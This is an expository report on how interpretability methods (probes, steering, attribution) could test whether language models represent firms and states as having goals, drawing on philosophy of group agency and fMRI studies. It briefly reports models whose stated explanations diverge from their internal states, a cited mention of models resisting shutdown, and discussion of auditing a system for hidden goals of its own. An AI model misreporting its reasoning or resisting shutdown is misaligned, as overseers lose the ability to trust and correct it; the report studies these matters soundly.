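# Detecting Representations of Institutional Goals Inside Trained World Models

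## The question, and how one looks inside a model

A language model is a computer program that learns to continue text. Suppose the text so far reads "After its own laboratory found listeria in a batch of frozen spinach, the company", and the model gives a high probability to "recalled the product". This prediction is sensible because most food companies would recall the spinach, and most news stories about such cases describe a recall.

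A model could complete a sentence about a company and listeria with "voluntary recall" for several reasons. Its internal state might represent the company as having a goal, such as keeping its licence and its customers, and the recall as a means to that goal. It might instead represent facts about people, such as that food-safety managers usually report what they find, or that this firm's chief executive has a cautious record. Or it might represent nothing about anybody's aims. "Voluntary recall" follows "company" and "listeria" so often in press notices that a model could finish the sentence from word patterns alone. The completion is the same in each case, so it can't reveal which process produced it.

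Changing the story helps a little in telling whether a model represents the company's goal or relies on stock phrases. If the batch of spinach never left the warehouse, a recall is pointless, and a company that wants to protect its customers will destroy the batch instead. A model that relies on stock phrases might still predict a recall, but it might also have learned a stock phrase for warehouses. So there is reason to examine the model's internal state and ask whether it represents a firm, a ministry or a state as something with goals. In this report, an "institution" is any organised collective of this kind that outlasts changes in its members. A "world model" is a trained network whose internal states carry information about the situations behind the data it predicts.

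### Layers, activations and directions

During training, the network processes an enormous body of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. Programmers don't write the rules for these predictions. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors*, a lay account from the research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, compares the result to a trained animal rather than to software built to a specification.

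Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers for every token, changes it using information from earlier tokens, and passes it to the next layer. The list at a given layer and token is called an activation, and in a mid-sized model it contains thousands of numbers. Researchers often read the activation at the last token before the prediction because, as *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) explains, in the usual design information can only affect the next token if it is present in that final state. Whatever made "recalled" likely, whether a goal, a manager or a phrase, must therefore have left some trace by the time the network finished processing the word "company".

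A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, and position in that space carries meaning. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) illustrates this with "country", "town" and "city", which might sit close together, some way from a second cluster of "income", "payment" and "costs". The steps between points can carry meaning too. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) recounts a well-known result from 2013, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point near "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the step from "king" to "queen". A shared step like this is a direction in activation space, and the working assumption behind much of the research is that a property of the thing described corresponds to how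 far the activation lies along some direction. "This company wants to keep its customers" could be such a property, but it may not be, and a single direction may not be enough to represent it.

### Probes, steering and attribution

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations, without changing the model. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* the properties are things a player cannot see, such as an opponent's private cards or hidden role. If the probe predicts the property well on cases that weren't in its training data, the property is decodable, but this doesn't establish that the model uses it.

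Steering tests whether the model uses a representation. The researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes. Steering doesn't always work, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) examines one suspected reason, that a steering vector may work only when the examples used to build it express the concept cleanly. This is a concern for steering a model's representation of a company's goal, because texts about companies with different goals usually differ in many other ways.

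Attribution traces an output back to the words in the prompt, the components inside the network, or the documents in the training data that produced it. For the spinach sentence, one might trace "recalled" back to the word "listeria", to a handful of components in the middle layers, or to a few thousand old recall notices. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the second kind of tracing to examine whether a fairly small set of components in four models is responsible for their sensitivity to the difference between animate and inanimate nouns. Nouns for companies don't fit neatly into either group, because a sentence like "The company decided" pairs a noun for something that isn't alive with a verb that normally takes a living subject.

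*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) combines probing and steering in a study of motives. Wu and Shi gave the language model Gemma 4 12B a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. In most versions, the physician reports it. The model then rated how far he acted from duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm the colleague. Wu and Shi also trained a probe for each motive on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differ only in the sentence giving the person's reason. They put the probe readings and the model's ratings on the same scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite.

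When the physician reported the fraud internally, the probe for duty read 0.69, while the model's rating was 1.18. The gap was wider for concern for others, with a probe reading of 0.05 and a rating of 0.79. For the two malevolent motives, the readings and ratings were both low and did not detectably differ. Because a low reading could just mean the probe was bad, Wu and Shi also tested versions in which the text says outright that the physician wanted to harm his colleague. The probe then read between 0.90 and 1.01. Finally, they steered the model by pushing the activation along the direction for a malevolent motive. This raised the ratings of both malevolent motives to the level human readers gave, but the rating for duty fell only after a push so strong that the ratings of the other motives had overshot the human ratings.

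If Wu and Shi had only asked the model about the physician's motives, its answers would have shown more duty and more concern for others than their probes found inside it. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, report a similar mismatch in finance between the internal features that contributed to a model's answers and the explanations the model gave for them. So asking a model whether the spinach company has goals is a poor substitute for looking inside. The model may say yes because people talk about companies that way.

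### Why the question arises for Scientist AI

Scientist AI is Bengio's proposal for a system that explains data with theories, the way a scientist does, and has no goals of its own. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe its two parts, a generator that proposes hypotheses and an estimator that assigns them probabilities. The estimator gets no feedback during training about how its answers affect the world, so it has no signal from which to learn to prefer one outcome over another.

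The design also rewrites most sources in the training data as records of who said what, because people write text for their own purposes and are often wrong or lying. "The spinach is safe" becomes "the company stated on 3 March that the spinach is safe", which is true even if the spinach is unsafe, and the system must then infer whether the claim itself holds. The speaker in such a record can be a collective. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the formal safety argument, uses a statement from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ as its example. Its definition of such a record requires "a named agent", which can be an organisation as well as a person. Fornasiere and colleagues use an engineering team's report, and remark that an error in it would tell us something about the team's reasoning. The format of the record doesn't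 determine whether the system would treat the organisation as one mind or as shorthand for the people in it.

Bengio and colleagues class agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so one can generally only infer their probability. But to judge whether the spinach is safe, the system has to consider why the company said it was. A good Scientist AI would therefore contain many descriptions of goals, even if the design works perfectly and it has no goals of its own. If an auditor finds a direction in its activations that tracks something like "keep the product on the shelves", the system is working as designed if that goal is the company's, but the design has failed if the goal is the system's own.

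The proposal's first answer is to require the generator to state in plain language the hidden causes it relies on. Bengio and colleagues argue that an explanation involving an agent should then appear where an auditor can read it. They concede that internal representations which never reach language could hold beliefs the system cannot state. But they argue that a hidden goal would do serious harm only through many coordinated errors, that such patterns are rare, and that nothing in the training rewards them. If so, the safety case does not require anyone to read every internal state. The argument seems reasonable as far as it goes, but it rests on assumptions about rarity, and an auditor who could read the internal states would have a way to check them.

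All the experiments described so far used ordinary language models. LawZero is still building Scientist AI, and the formal paper lists requirements for rewriting sources but doesn't give a finished algorithm. It also says the predictor should not start from a pretrained language model. Findings about Gemma therefore apply to Scientist AI only by analogy, and the analogy could fail in either direction.

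### A goal the model represents and a goal the model has

Bengio and colleagues distinguish honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence events. In the spinach case, a model that represents the company as wanting to protect its sales may use that goal to forecast, correctly, that the company will delay the recall. A model that itself had the goal of protecting the company's sales would give a food inspector a less accurate answer, saying that the spinach is probably fine.

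Fornasiere and colleagues define a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine qualifies, since it prefers winning. In their view, a language model that only matches the distribution of human text does not, though further training or the software around it can easily make it goal-directed. *Goals Without Authors*, from the same organisation, argues however that a model which learns to imitate people who have goals becomes somewhat goal-directed in the process, and it cites models that resist being shut down. The two positions are more or less compatible, because a model can have no preference about which text is likely and still act out the aims of the people it learned from when someone uses it to produce text.

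The boundary between goals a model represents and goals it has is less clear than the spinach example suggests. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters during their first stage of training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. If so, the Assistant's goals begin as represented goals, like the spinach company's, but differ in that they steer what the system does next. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a goal is the model's own from the content of a representation alone, and has to find out what the representation controls. If the direction for "keep the product on the shelves" affects only forecasts about that company, it probably describes the company, but if it also shifts answers about whether listeria is dangerous, the goal may be the model's own.

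A goal may also belong to whoever wrote the text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) treats documents as the products of agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, so the opening of a document narrows down what its author believes and wants. A reporter who writes about the recall has different aims from the company. The author of the company's press release has nearly the same aims as the company, so a researcher who trained a probe on press releases could easily confuse the author's goals with the company's.

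Behavioural studies of models and states require the same careful reading. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) had models take positions on United Nations resolutions without assigning them a country to speak for. In the study's comparison for the modern period, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, both American models, were further from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council. The Chinese model DeepSeek was closest to France. Because the models had no assigned country, these results don't show how they represent the goals of France or China.

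### What direct evidence exists

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a model internally represents a firm or a state as having goals. The case therefore has to rest on indirect evidence, which relates to the question in different ways.

Some studies examine how models represent firms or countries, but don't test whether models represent their goals. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) extracts a component for the firm's identity from the lists of numbers that language models compute for news articles. Together with a second component, built from the kinds of news a firm gets, it helps explain valuations and growth forecasts for firms left out of the fitting. A model could encode all of this without representing the firm as having goals. *The Culture Within* (2026) measures how much naming a country changes a model's internal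 state, for 75 countries and three models, and finds that naming the United States changes it least. The study covers cultural norms and doesn't test for representations of a government's goals.

Other work probes for a relevant property, but in individuals rather than institutions. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probe for five features of blame, including foreknowledge and intention. They define intention as whether an agent acted deliberately, according to a goal or plan. In one of their stories, a general orders an artillery strike through a platoon leader and a soldier, and the strike injures workers the general didn't know about. The questions are about how much to blame the general, the platoon leader and the soldier, not the army.

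Wu and Shi's study is the closest of these, and it has the same gap. The story includes an insurer and a clinic, but all four probes read the physician's motives. Rewriting the texts so that the insurer acts and has the motives would not be hard, but interpreting the result would be harder. A probe that fires on "the insurer wanted to punish the clinic" could be picking up the insurer's aim, the temper of the people who run it, or the word "punish".

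## An institution as an agent or as a summary of its members

Suppose a language model is given the start of a news story, "After its neighbour seized two fishing boats, the cabinet voted to", and gives the highest probability to "impose sanctions". As with the spinach recall, the model could reach this prediction in several ways, four of which need names.

Under the agent account, the model represents the cabinet itself as pursuing a goal, such as getting the boats back without a war, and predicts sanctions because they serve that goal. Under the population account, the model represents facts about the ministers, such as how many are hawks, and predicts the decision from those facts. It may need only an average or a head count, and nothing in the network represents a goal of the cabinet's. Under the leader account, the model treats "the cabinet" as the prime minister and predicts what one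 person with the prime minister's record would do. Under the wording account, the model has learned only which phrases tend to follow "the cabinet voted to" in stories about seized boats.

A single model may represent different institutions in different ways. It could treat a family firm as its owner, treat a central bank as an agent, and only reproduce stock phrases about an obscure agency. So the question of whether a model represents institutions as agents has a clear answer only for a particular institution and a particular kind of prediction.

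### Changing the people and changing the situation

Researchers can tell some of these accounts apart by changing the story. Member replacement changes the people and keeps the institution's purpose and rules fixed, or does the reverse. For example, the story might add that every minister resigned last month and that the new ones signed the same coalition agreement. If the model represents a goal of the cabinet, its prediction should hardly change. If it relies on a head count of hawks, the prediction should change whenever the number of hawks does. If it relies on the prime minister, the prediction should change only if the new prime minister is a different sort from the old one. In the reverse test, the ministers stay, but parliament turns them into a caretaker government whose only task is to run an election. The prediction should then change if the model represents a goal of the cabinet,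 but not if it relies on a plain head count.

Real institutions rarely provide such clean cases, because new ministers bring new aims and organisations tend to hire people who already fit. Invented stories are easier to work with, since the researcher can state that the purpose and rules are the same.

Member replacement can't detect a model that relies on stock phrases, because "the cabinet voted to" is the same phrase whoever sits in the cabinet. To detect one, researchers need means switching, in which they change which action serves the goal and check whether the predicted action changes too. If the neighbour trades with no one, sanctions are useless, and a cabinet that wants its boats back would look for a mediator instead. A model that has only learned phrases would probably still predict sanctions. But a model that represents the individual ministers' goals would also drop sanctions,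 so means switching can't separate the agent account from the population account. A researcher who wants to establish the agent account has to use both tests.

| Account | New people, same purpose and rules | Same people, new purpose | Usual action no longer serves the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Prediction stays | Prediction changes | Prediction changes |
| Population | Changes if the new people differ | Stays | Changes if the model represents the members' aims |
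| Leader | Changes if the new leader differs | Stays | Changes if the model represents the leader's aims |
| Wording | Stays | Stays, unless the new purpose brings its own stock phrases | Stays, unless the new situation has its own stock phrases |

### What counts as a represented goal

A pattern in a model's activations is an institution-level goal representation if it meets four conditions:

1. It is tied to the institution. The pattern appears when a text is about this institution, even if the text describes the institution without naming it, and it differs for institutions with other goals.
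2. It survives member replacement. The pattern stays the same when the people change and the purpose and rules don't, and it changes when the purpose does.
3. It combines with circumstances to select means. The same goal leads to different predicted actions in different circumstances, and different goals lead to different actions in the same circumstances.
4. The model's predictions depend on it. If a researcher alters the pattern, the predicted actions change as they would for an institution with a different goal.

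If the spinach company wants to protect its customers, it would recall an unsafe batch that has reached the shops and destroy one that is still in the warehouse. If it only wants to keep this month's costs down, it might say nothing about the first batch and ship the second. Two goals and two circumstances give four predictions. A model could have memorised four phrases, so a convincing test needs many more circumstances, preferably including some that rarely come up in the news.

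Requiring that predictions depend on the pattern excludes information that a probe can decode but the model does not use. For example, a probe might decode a purpose only because the story mentioned the coalition agreement a sentence earlier.

A pattern may also meet a condition only partly. For example, it might persist when a firm's whole staff is replaced but not when its founder is, which would put it somewhere between the agent account and the leader account.

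### Whether firms have goals

Economists and philosophers disagree about whether real institutions pursue goals at all. In *Theory of the Firm*, the economists Jensen and Meckling (1976) argue that they don't. They describe most organisations as legal fictions, meaning that the law allows people to treat an organisation as if it were an individual. In their view, it is really a set of contracts among individuals, including employees, suppliers, customers and creditors. They apply this view to universities, hospitals, cities and the federal government as well as to firms.

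The individuals have conflicting objectives, which the contracts bring into balance. What people call the firm's behaviour results from this balancing, much as a price results from trading in a market. Jensen and Meckling therefore considered it "seriously misleading" to ask what a firm's objective should be or whether it has social responsibilities. They noted that people seldom think of the wheat market as an individual, but often think of organisations "as if they were persons with motivations and intentions".

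Jensen and Meckling argued that a manager who has sold part of the firm to outside shareholders will run it so that it is worth less than if he still owned all of it, because he can use some of its resources to suit himself while the other shareholders bear part of the cost. They can monitor him, and he can bind himself by contract, but both cost money and some loss generally remains. A forecaster will therefore do better by considering the manager's interests than by assuming that the firm maximises its own value. That assumption will be somewhat wrong, and the size of the manager's stake helps explain the error.

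Gindis (2009) objects that economists who describe firms this way either deny that the firm exists, by calling it a legal fiction or a shorthand expression, or reduce it to an aggregate of its parts. This distinction is also useful for studying models. A model that aggregates the parts fits the population account, whereas a model for which the firm's name is only shorthand might fit the leader account or the wording account.

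The comparison with a market also makes means switching harder to interpret. When a port closes, traders send their wheat by rail, and the market keeps supplying the cities although nobody set that as its goal. So an institution can adapt its actions to circumstances without having a goal of its own. A forecaster might still find it convenient to treat the market as if it wanted to deliver wheat, and a language model might represent it that way too.

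### Three judges and one verdict

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit take a more favourable view of group goals. According to List's summary of their book *Group Agency* in *Group agency and social ontology*, they hold that good social science often has to ascribe beliefs and desires to groups as well as to individuals. They also hold that group agency has "individualistic" foundations, so a group is nothing mysterious over and above what its members do.

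To be an agent, a group needs an organisational structure for forming collective judgments, such as a voting procedure or a deliberation protocol. Courts and expert panels have such a structure. *Collective Wisdom*, a paper on how groups form judgments, gives a random crowd of pedestrians as an example of a group that is not an agent, because it lacks the required integration.

The standard example of why the structure matters also involves a court. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it.

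| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of three judges accept that the contract was valid, two accept that the defendant breached it, and two deny that he is liable. Each judge is consistent, but the majority judgments contradict one another. The defendant loses if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from the results, but he wins if it votes only on the conclusion. The judges' opinions are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on the court's procedure.

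This problem, known as the discursive dilemma, also arises outside contract law. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, cite their earlier proof that no procedure for combining individual judgments can satisfy certain minimal conditions and always give consistent results. A group can also differ from its members more than in the example. If liability had a third requirement and each judge rejected a different one, a court that voted on the requirements would find each one met by two votes to one and hold the defendant liable, although none of the judges thought he was.

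The dilemma rules out a simple version of the population account for such courts. A model that predicts the verdict by counting how many judges think the defendant is liable will get it wrong whenever the court votes premise by premise. A model can still predict the verdict without representing any view held by the court, if it represents the procedure and the judges' opinions on each premise. According to *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012), *Group Agency* draws the stronger conclusion that facts about groups are not readily reducible to facts about individuals and can't be predicted from them. The 2012 paper replies that this does not follow from the fact that a group may believe what few members believe, or from the fact that its belief on one question may depend on members' attitudes to other questions.

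*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test of the argument and finds that the dilemma reveals no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that the theory of combining judgments is relevant to designing institutions but is of little help in deciding whether groups have minds. For studying models, the critics seem to be right. A model with enough information about the members and the rules could always compute the verdict. Keeping a single variable for the court's position might be more efficient, but the dilemma doesn't show that the model does this.

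List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, offer a better argument for describing institutions as such, one that doesn't depend on contradictory votes. They propose that an explanation has to refer to the institution when a social regularity persists through changes in the individuals who bring it about. If a ministry reacts to a budget cut in the same way under five ministers with different characters, a description of any one minister misses what the five cases have in common. Member replacement applies the same idea to a model's predictions.

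### Three ways to explain what a state does

However, behaviour that persists when the people change is not enough to show that an institution has a goal. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) distinguishes three ways of explaining what states do. In one of them, behaviour outlasts the people without serving any goal of the state.

Allison observed that most analysts treat a nation as a single rational decision-maker with one set of goals, an approach he called the rational policy model. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush used it to explain why the Soviet Union placed missiles in Cuba in 1962, checking each objective the Soviets might have had against the details of the deployment. They rejected the idea that Moscow was merely probing American intentions, because it had installed intermediate-range missiles, which were more expensive and more visible, alongside the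 medium-range ones. Means switching relies on the same reasoning, that the choice of means is evidence about the goal. Hans Morgenthau, another of Allison's examples, praised the method for revealing an "astounding continuity in foreign policy" whatever the motives and character of successive statesmen. This amounts to claiming that a state's goals survive member replacement.

Allison thought this approach should be supplemented, if not replaced. His organisational process model treats what a state does as the output of large organisations that follow standard procedures. On this model, the best explanation of what an organisation does today is that it already had a routine for doing that sort of thing yesterday. His bureaucratic politics model treats the same events as the result of bargaining among officials who have different aims and unequal power.

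He illustrated the difference with a chess game that an observer can follow only as moves on a screen. The observer will naturally assume that one player is trying to win. After several games, though, the moves might suggest a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or several players who bargain over every move. For example, a black rook might make a move that loses a black knight and gains the team nothing, but leaves the rook as the chief guardian of its side of the board. Moves like this, which are bad for the team but good for one of its members, are the best evidence that the team is not controlled by a single player.

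The rational policy model corresponds to the agent account. Bureaucratic politics corresponds to a population account in which some members count for more than others, and it becomes the leader account if one official has all the power. Organisational process doesn't match any of the four accounts. A routine belongs to the institution, survives the departure of everyone who wrote it, and may be what a model uses to predict the institution's next move. It could therefore meet every condition for a represented goal except the one about means. A navy that enforces a blockade by the manual will keep following the manual when it no longer suits the situation, whereas a navy with a goal would change its method. A researcher who tested only for continuity through changes of staff could easily mistake a routine for a goal.

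Historians have not been entirely convinced by Allison's models. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of the 1999 edition of Allison's book, co-written with Philip Zelikow, Barton Bernstein acknowledges the book's influence but argues that it does not explain the crisis or resolve some of the first edition's conceptual problems. These objections matter less if one uses the models as hypotheses about how a network might predict a state's behavior, since a network could rely on a theory that explains the Cuban crisis poorly.

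### Being an agent and being represented as one

We can ask whether treating something as an agent predicts its behaviour well without first settling whether it is one. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on its beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires. His later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), adds that this holds for a system "whatever its innards".

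A goal is worth attributing to an institution only if it predicts what the institution will do in situations that nobody used to choose the goal. Dennett addressed this problem in replying to the objection that the strategy works on everything. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and so predict that it will stay put. Dennett replied that this gives us no predictive power we didn't already have, because we knew what the lectern would do and chose its desires to fit. People can do the same with institutions, since it is easy to think of a goal that fits whatever a ministry did last year.

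Dennett also considered Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They can predict the exact motions of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But they miss a real pattern unless they also see that countless other motions, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market. The pattern is robust to replacing the individual, as in List and Spiekermann's criterion.

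His discussion of thermostats bears on how specific a represented goal can be. One might describe a simple thermostat as wanting the room warmer, but the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its internal state has hardly any definite meaning. Each added connection to its surroundings, such as choosing its fuel, buying from the cheapest reliable dealer or checking the weather stripping, reduces the number of other jobs the device could do and makes the meaning of its states more definite. By the same reasoning, a pattern in a network that affects only whether the model predicts "sanctions" could mean almost anything. If it affects dozens of predictions, each in the way the cabinet's goal would require, it is much harder to interpret as something else.

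Whether an institution is an agent and whether a model represents it as one are separate questions. Even if Jensen and Meckling are right that no firm has motives, a model trained on newspapers could still represent firms as having them, because people write about firms that way. Allison noted that specialists, policy-makers and newspaper readers all tend to think of states as purposeful actors. Conversely, *Group Agency* may be right that courts and companies are agents, while a particular model predicts text about them from stock phrases alone. Finding a goal representation for a firm inside a network would be evidence that the intentional stance helps to predict text about the firm, but it would not settle whether the firm has motives.

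### A compromise without a common goal

A group that regularly does something none of its members would have chosen does not necessarily have a collective goal. Suppose the cabinet with the seized boats has two equally powerful camps. If the hawks decided alone, they would strike with probability 0.70, concede with probability 0.02 and impose sanctions with probability 0.28. For the doves, the probabilities of striking and conceding are swapped.

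The two standard ways to combine such probabilities are linear and logarithmic pooling. Linear pooling takes a weighted average. With equal weights, the probability of a strike is (0.70 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.36. Logarithmic pooling raises each probability to the power of its camp's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they add up to one. With equal weights, the products before rescaling are √(0.70 × 0.02) ≈ 0.118 for a strike, the same for conceding, and √(0.28 × 0.28) = 0.28 for sanctions. Dividing each by their sum, about 0.517, gives the pooled probabilities.

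| | Strike | Concede | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Doves | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Linear pool | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

Linear pooling amounts to picking a camp at random and letting it decide, so sanctions remain as unlikely as they were in either camp. Logarithmic pooling works more like a veto, in that an option one camp almost rules out remains unlikely even if the other camp strongly favors it. Sanctions then become the most likely choice, although neither camp prefers them. This result follows from the two camps' probabilities and the rule for combining them, though an observer might well conclude that the cabinet has a moderate goal of its own.

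This calculation is also easy for a neural network. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* that most networks end by computing a score for each option and converting the scores to probabilities, and that adding scores from several components before this conversion is equivalent to logarithmic pooling. So if one part of a network tracked the hawks and another tracked the doves, adding their scores could produce a prediction of sanctions.

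Lee and colleagues wanted to know when pooling makes every member better off. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and take the logarithm of the probability it gives an outcome as its utility, since language models learn by maximising log-probability. A member's welfare gap is its expected utility under the pooled distribution minus its expected utility under its own distribution:

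Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

Here Pᵢ is the member's distribution and P is the pool. A positive gap means the member does better, by its own standard, when the group decides.

They proved that under linear pooling no member can gain unless another loses, however many outcomes there are. With only two possible outcomes, two members who disagree face the same limit under logarithmic pooling, because making one outcome more likely makes the other less likely. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can make everyone strictly better off, but for some sets of members no choice of weights achieves this. A gain for one camp doesn't guarantee a gain for every faction inside it.

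The cabinet has three outcomes and uses logarithmic pooling, but it doesn't meet the condition. With natural logarithms, the hawks' expected utility is about −0.68 when they decide alone and −1.67 under the pool, a gap of about −0.98. The doves' gap is the same by symmetry. The main reason is that each camp gave one option a probability of only 0.02, and the pool raises it to 0.23. Both camps would gain from pooling if they already leaned towards sanctions and had nearly ruled out each other's alternative. For example, if the hawks' probabilities were 0.300, 0.001 and 0.699, and the doves' were the mirror image, the pool would put about 0.95 on sanctions, and each camp's gap would be about +0.09.

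Even this happier cabinet wouldn't establish the agent account. Lee and colleagues would call it a unanimously compositional group, and such a group can reasonably be said to hold together better than one whose members all lose, but its choice is still a function of what the members want. Splitting the model's prediction into the views of individual ministers wouldn't establish the summary account either. Lee and colleagues also proved that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of as many different components as one likes. A researcher could therefore always invent ministers whose pooled views match the prediction, even if the model represents only the cabinet's goal. Lee and colleagues caution that the components in their theory need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained network.

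A change of ministers would be more informative than the compromise itself. Suppose a reshuffle gives the hawks three-quarters of the weight but leaves the cabinet's purpose and rules unchanged. Under logarithmic pooling, the probability of a strike rises from 0.23 to 0.47, and the probability of sanctions falls from 0.54 to 0.45. If the model instead represents the cabinet's own goal, sanctions should remain the cabinet's clear first choice.

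## How human brains represent the minds of groups

People also have to predict what cabinets and companies will do. They might treat the group as something with a mind, think about its members, or fall back on familiar phrases. In the early 2010s, two research teams used brain scans to study how people do this. A network trained on text could work quite differently from a human brain, but language models learn from what people write about institutions, and anyone studying a network will face some of the same problems of experimental design.

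Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014) began *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions* by observing that "Acme Corp. is in debt" can be true when every employee and stockholder is rich, and false when every employee is in debt. If people understand "Acme wants" in the same way, they should sometimes attribute a desire to the company that they would deny to all its members. But the company's name could also be shorthand for its members. For example, people tend to agree that a fraternity got drunk if each of its members got drunk as a member, though presumably nobody thinks the organisation itself drank.

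### Attributing a preference to a committee

In the first experiment, 116 Yale students and faculty each read eight short stories. In four, all the members had a mental state that the group might lack. For example, the members of an organisation that fights the death penalty are also interested in American history, so they set up a historical society with exactly the same members. In the other four, the group might have a mental state that none of the members had. In one, some members of a community association want punk at an event and can't stand classical music, others want the opposite, and the association settles on classic rock.

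Some participants then rated whether the group had the mental state, some whether any member had it, and some whether each member had it, on a scale from 1 ("No") to 7 ("Yes"). For stories like the historical society, participants agreed less when the question was about the group (the choice of question accounted for 42% of the variation in ratings), while for stories like the community association they agreed more (62%). The average rating for the group in the second kind of story was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants did accept that the association preferred classic rock.

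In the historical society case, the people stayed the same but the purpose changed, and participants' answers changed with the purpose. The community association resembles the cabinet that compromises on sanctions, and participants were willing to call the compromise the association's own preference. So people who write about institutions may attribute a goal to a group even when they could adequately explain its behavior in terms of its members.

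Judgments of blame provide similar evidence. Michael and Szigeti's *The Group Knobe Effect* found that people's willingness to attribute an intention to a group depends on whether a side effect of the group's action is good or bad. This held even when people attributed the intention to the group as a whole and not to each member.

In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Jenkins explained why her team didn't rely on the questionnaire alone. Participants might have been attributing something other than a mental state to the group, or they might have used different mental processes from those they use to think about individual people.

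### Locating the regions with a separate task

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which indicate brain activity in small volumes called voxels. Earlier studies had linked several regions to thinking about other people's minds, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Jenkins and colleagues examined three of these regions: the medial prefrontal cortex (behind the forehead), the right temporo-parietal junction (above and behind the right ear), and the precuneus (on the brain's inner surface, towards the back of the head).

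The researchers first located these regions in each of 19 participants with a separate task that involved no groups. Participants read stories about a person's belief, such as where a hidden object is, and stories about physical representations, such as an outdated photograph. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep track of a representation that may not match the world, but only the first involves a mind. The researchers then identified clusters of voxels that were more active during the belief stories. They found the right temporo-parietal junction and the precuneus in all 19 participants, and the medial prefrontal cortex in 17.

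Jenkins and colleagues chose the regions because they responded to individual people's beliefs, so the response to companies had no influence on the choice. This guards against a kind of cherry-picking. A researcher who searched the whole brain for areas that respond to companies would probably find some, a few of them by chance, and wouldn't know whether they had anything to do with minds.

In the main task, participants read 180 short statements. Each statement came from a set of three versions with different subjects, and no participant saw more than one version from a set. In one set, there is little real data on agricultural production, and either George Hailwood "was sure" that rutabaga production was going down, United Food Corp. was sure of it, or the statistics showed it. The table gives the results, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations.

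| Region | Person against control | Company against control | Person against company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medial prefrontal cortex | *t* = 2.28, *d* = 0.57 | *t* = 2.22, *d* = 0.55 | *t* = 0.69, *p* = 0.50 |
| Right temporo-parietal junction | *t* = 2.43, *d* = 0.57 | *t* = 2.39, *d* = 0.56 | *t* = 0.09, *p* = 0.93 |
| Precuneus | *t* = 5.99, *d* = 1.41 | *t* = 6.32, *d* = 1.49 | *t* = 1.51, *p* = 0.15 |

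All three regions responded more to the person and to the company than to the control, with no detectable difference between the responses to the person and the company. The right temporo-parietal junction is the most interesting of the three because, in earlier studies, it responded much more to beliefs than to a person's looks, hunger or preferences. The medial prefrontal cortex had tended to respond less to people who were distant from the participant, so it would not have been surprising if it had responded less to companies.

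The words "was sure" appeared only in the sentences about people and companies, so the wording alone might explain these results. Jenkins and colleagues therefore added a task without mental-state words. In one example, which is very close to the spinach case, participants read that some asparagus might be contaminated by bacteria and chose whether George Hailwood (or United Food Corp.) would be more likely to recall it all or cover up the incident.

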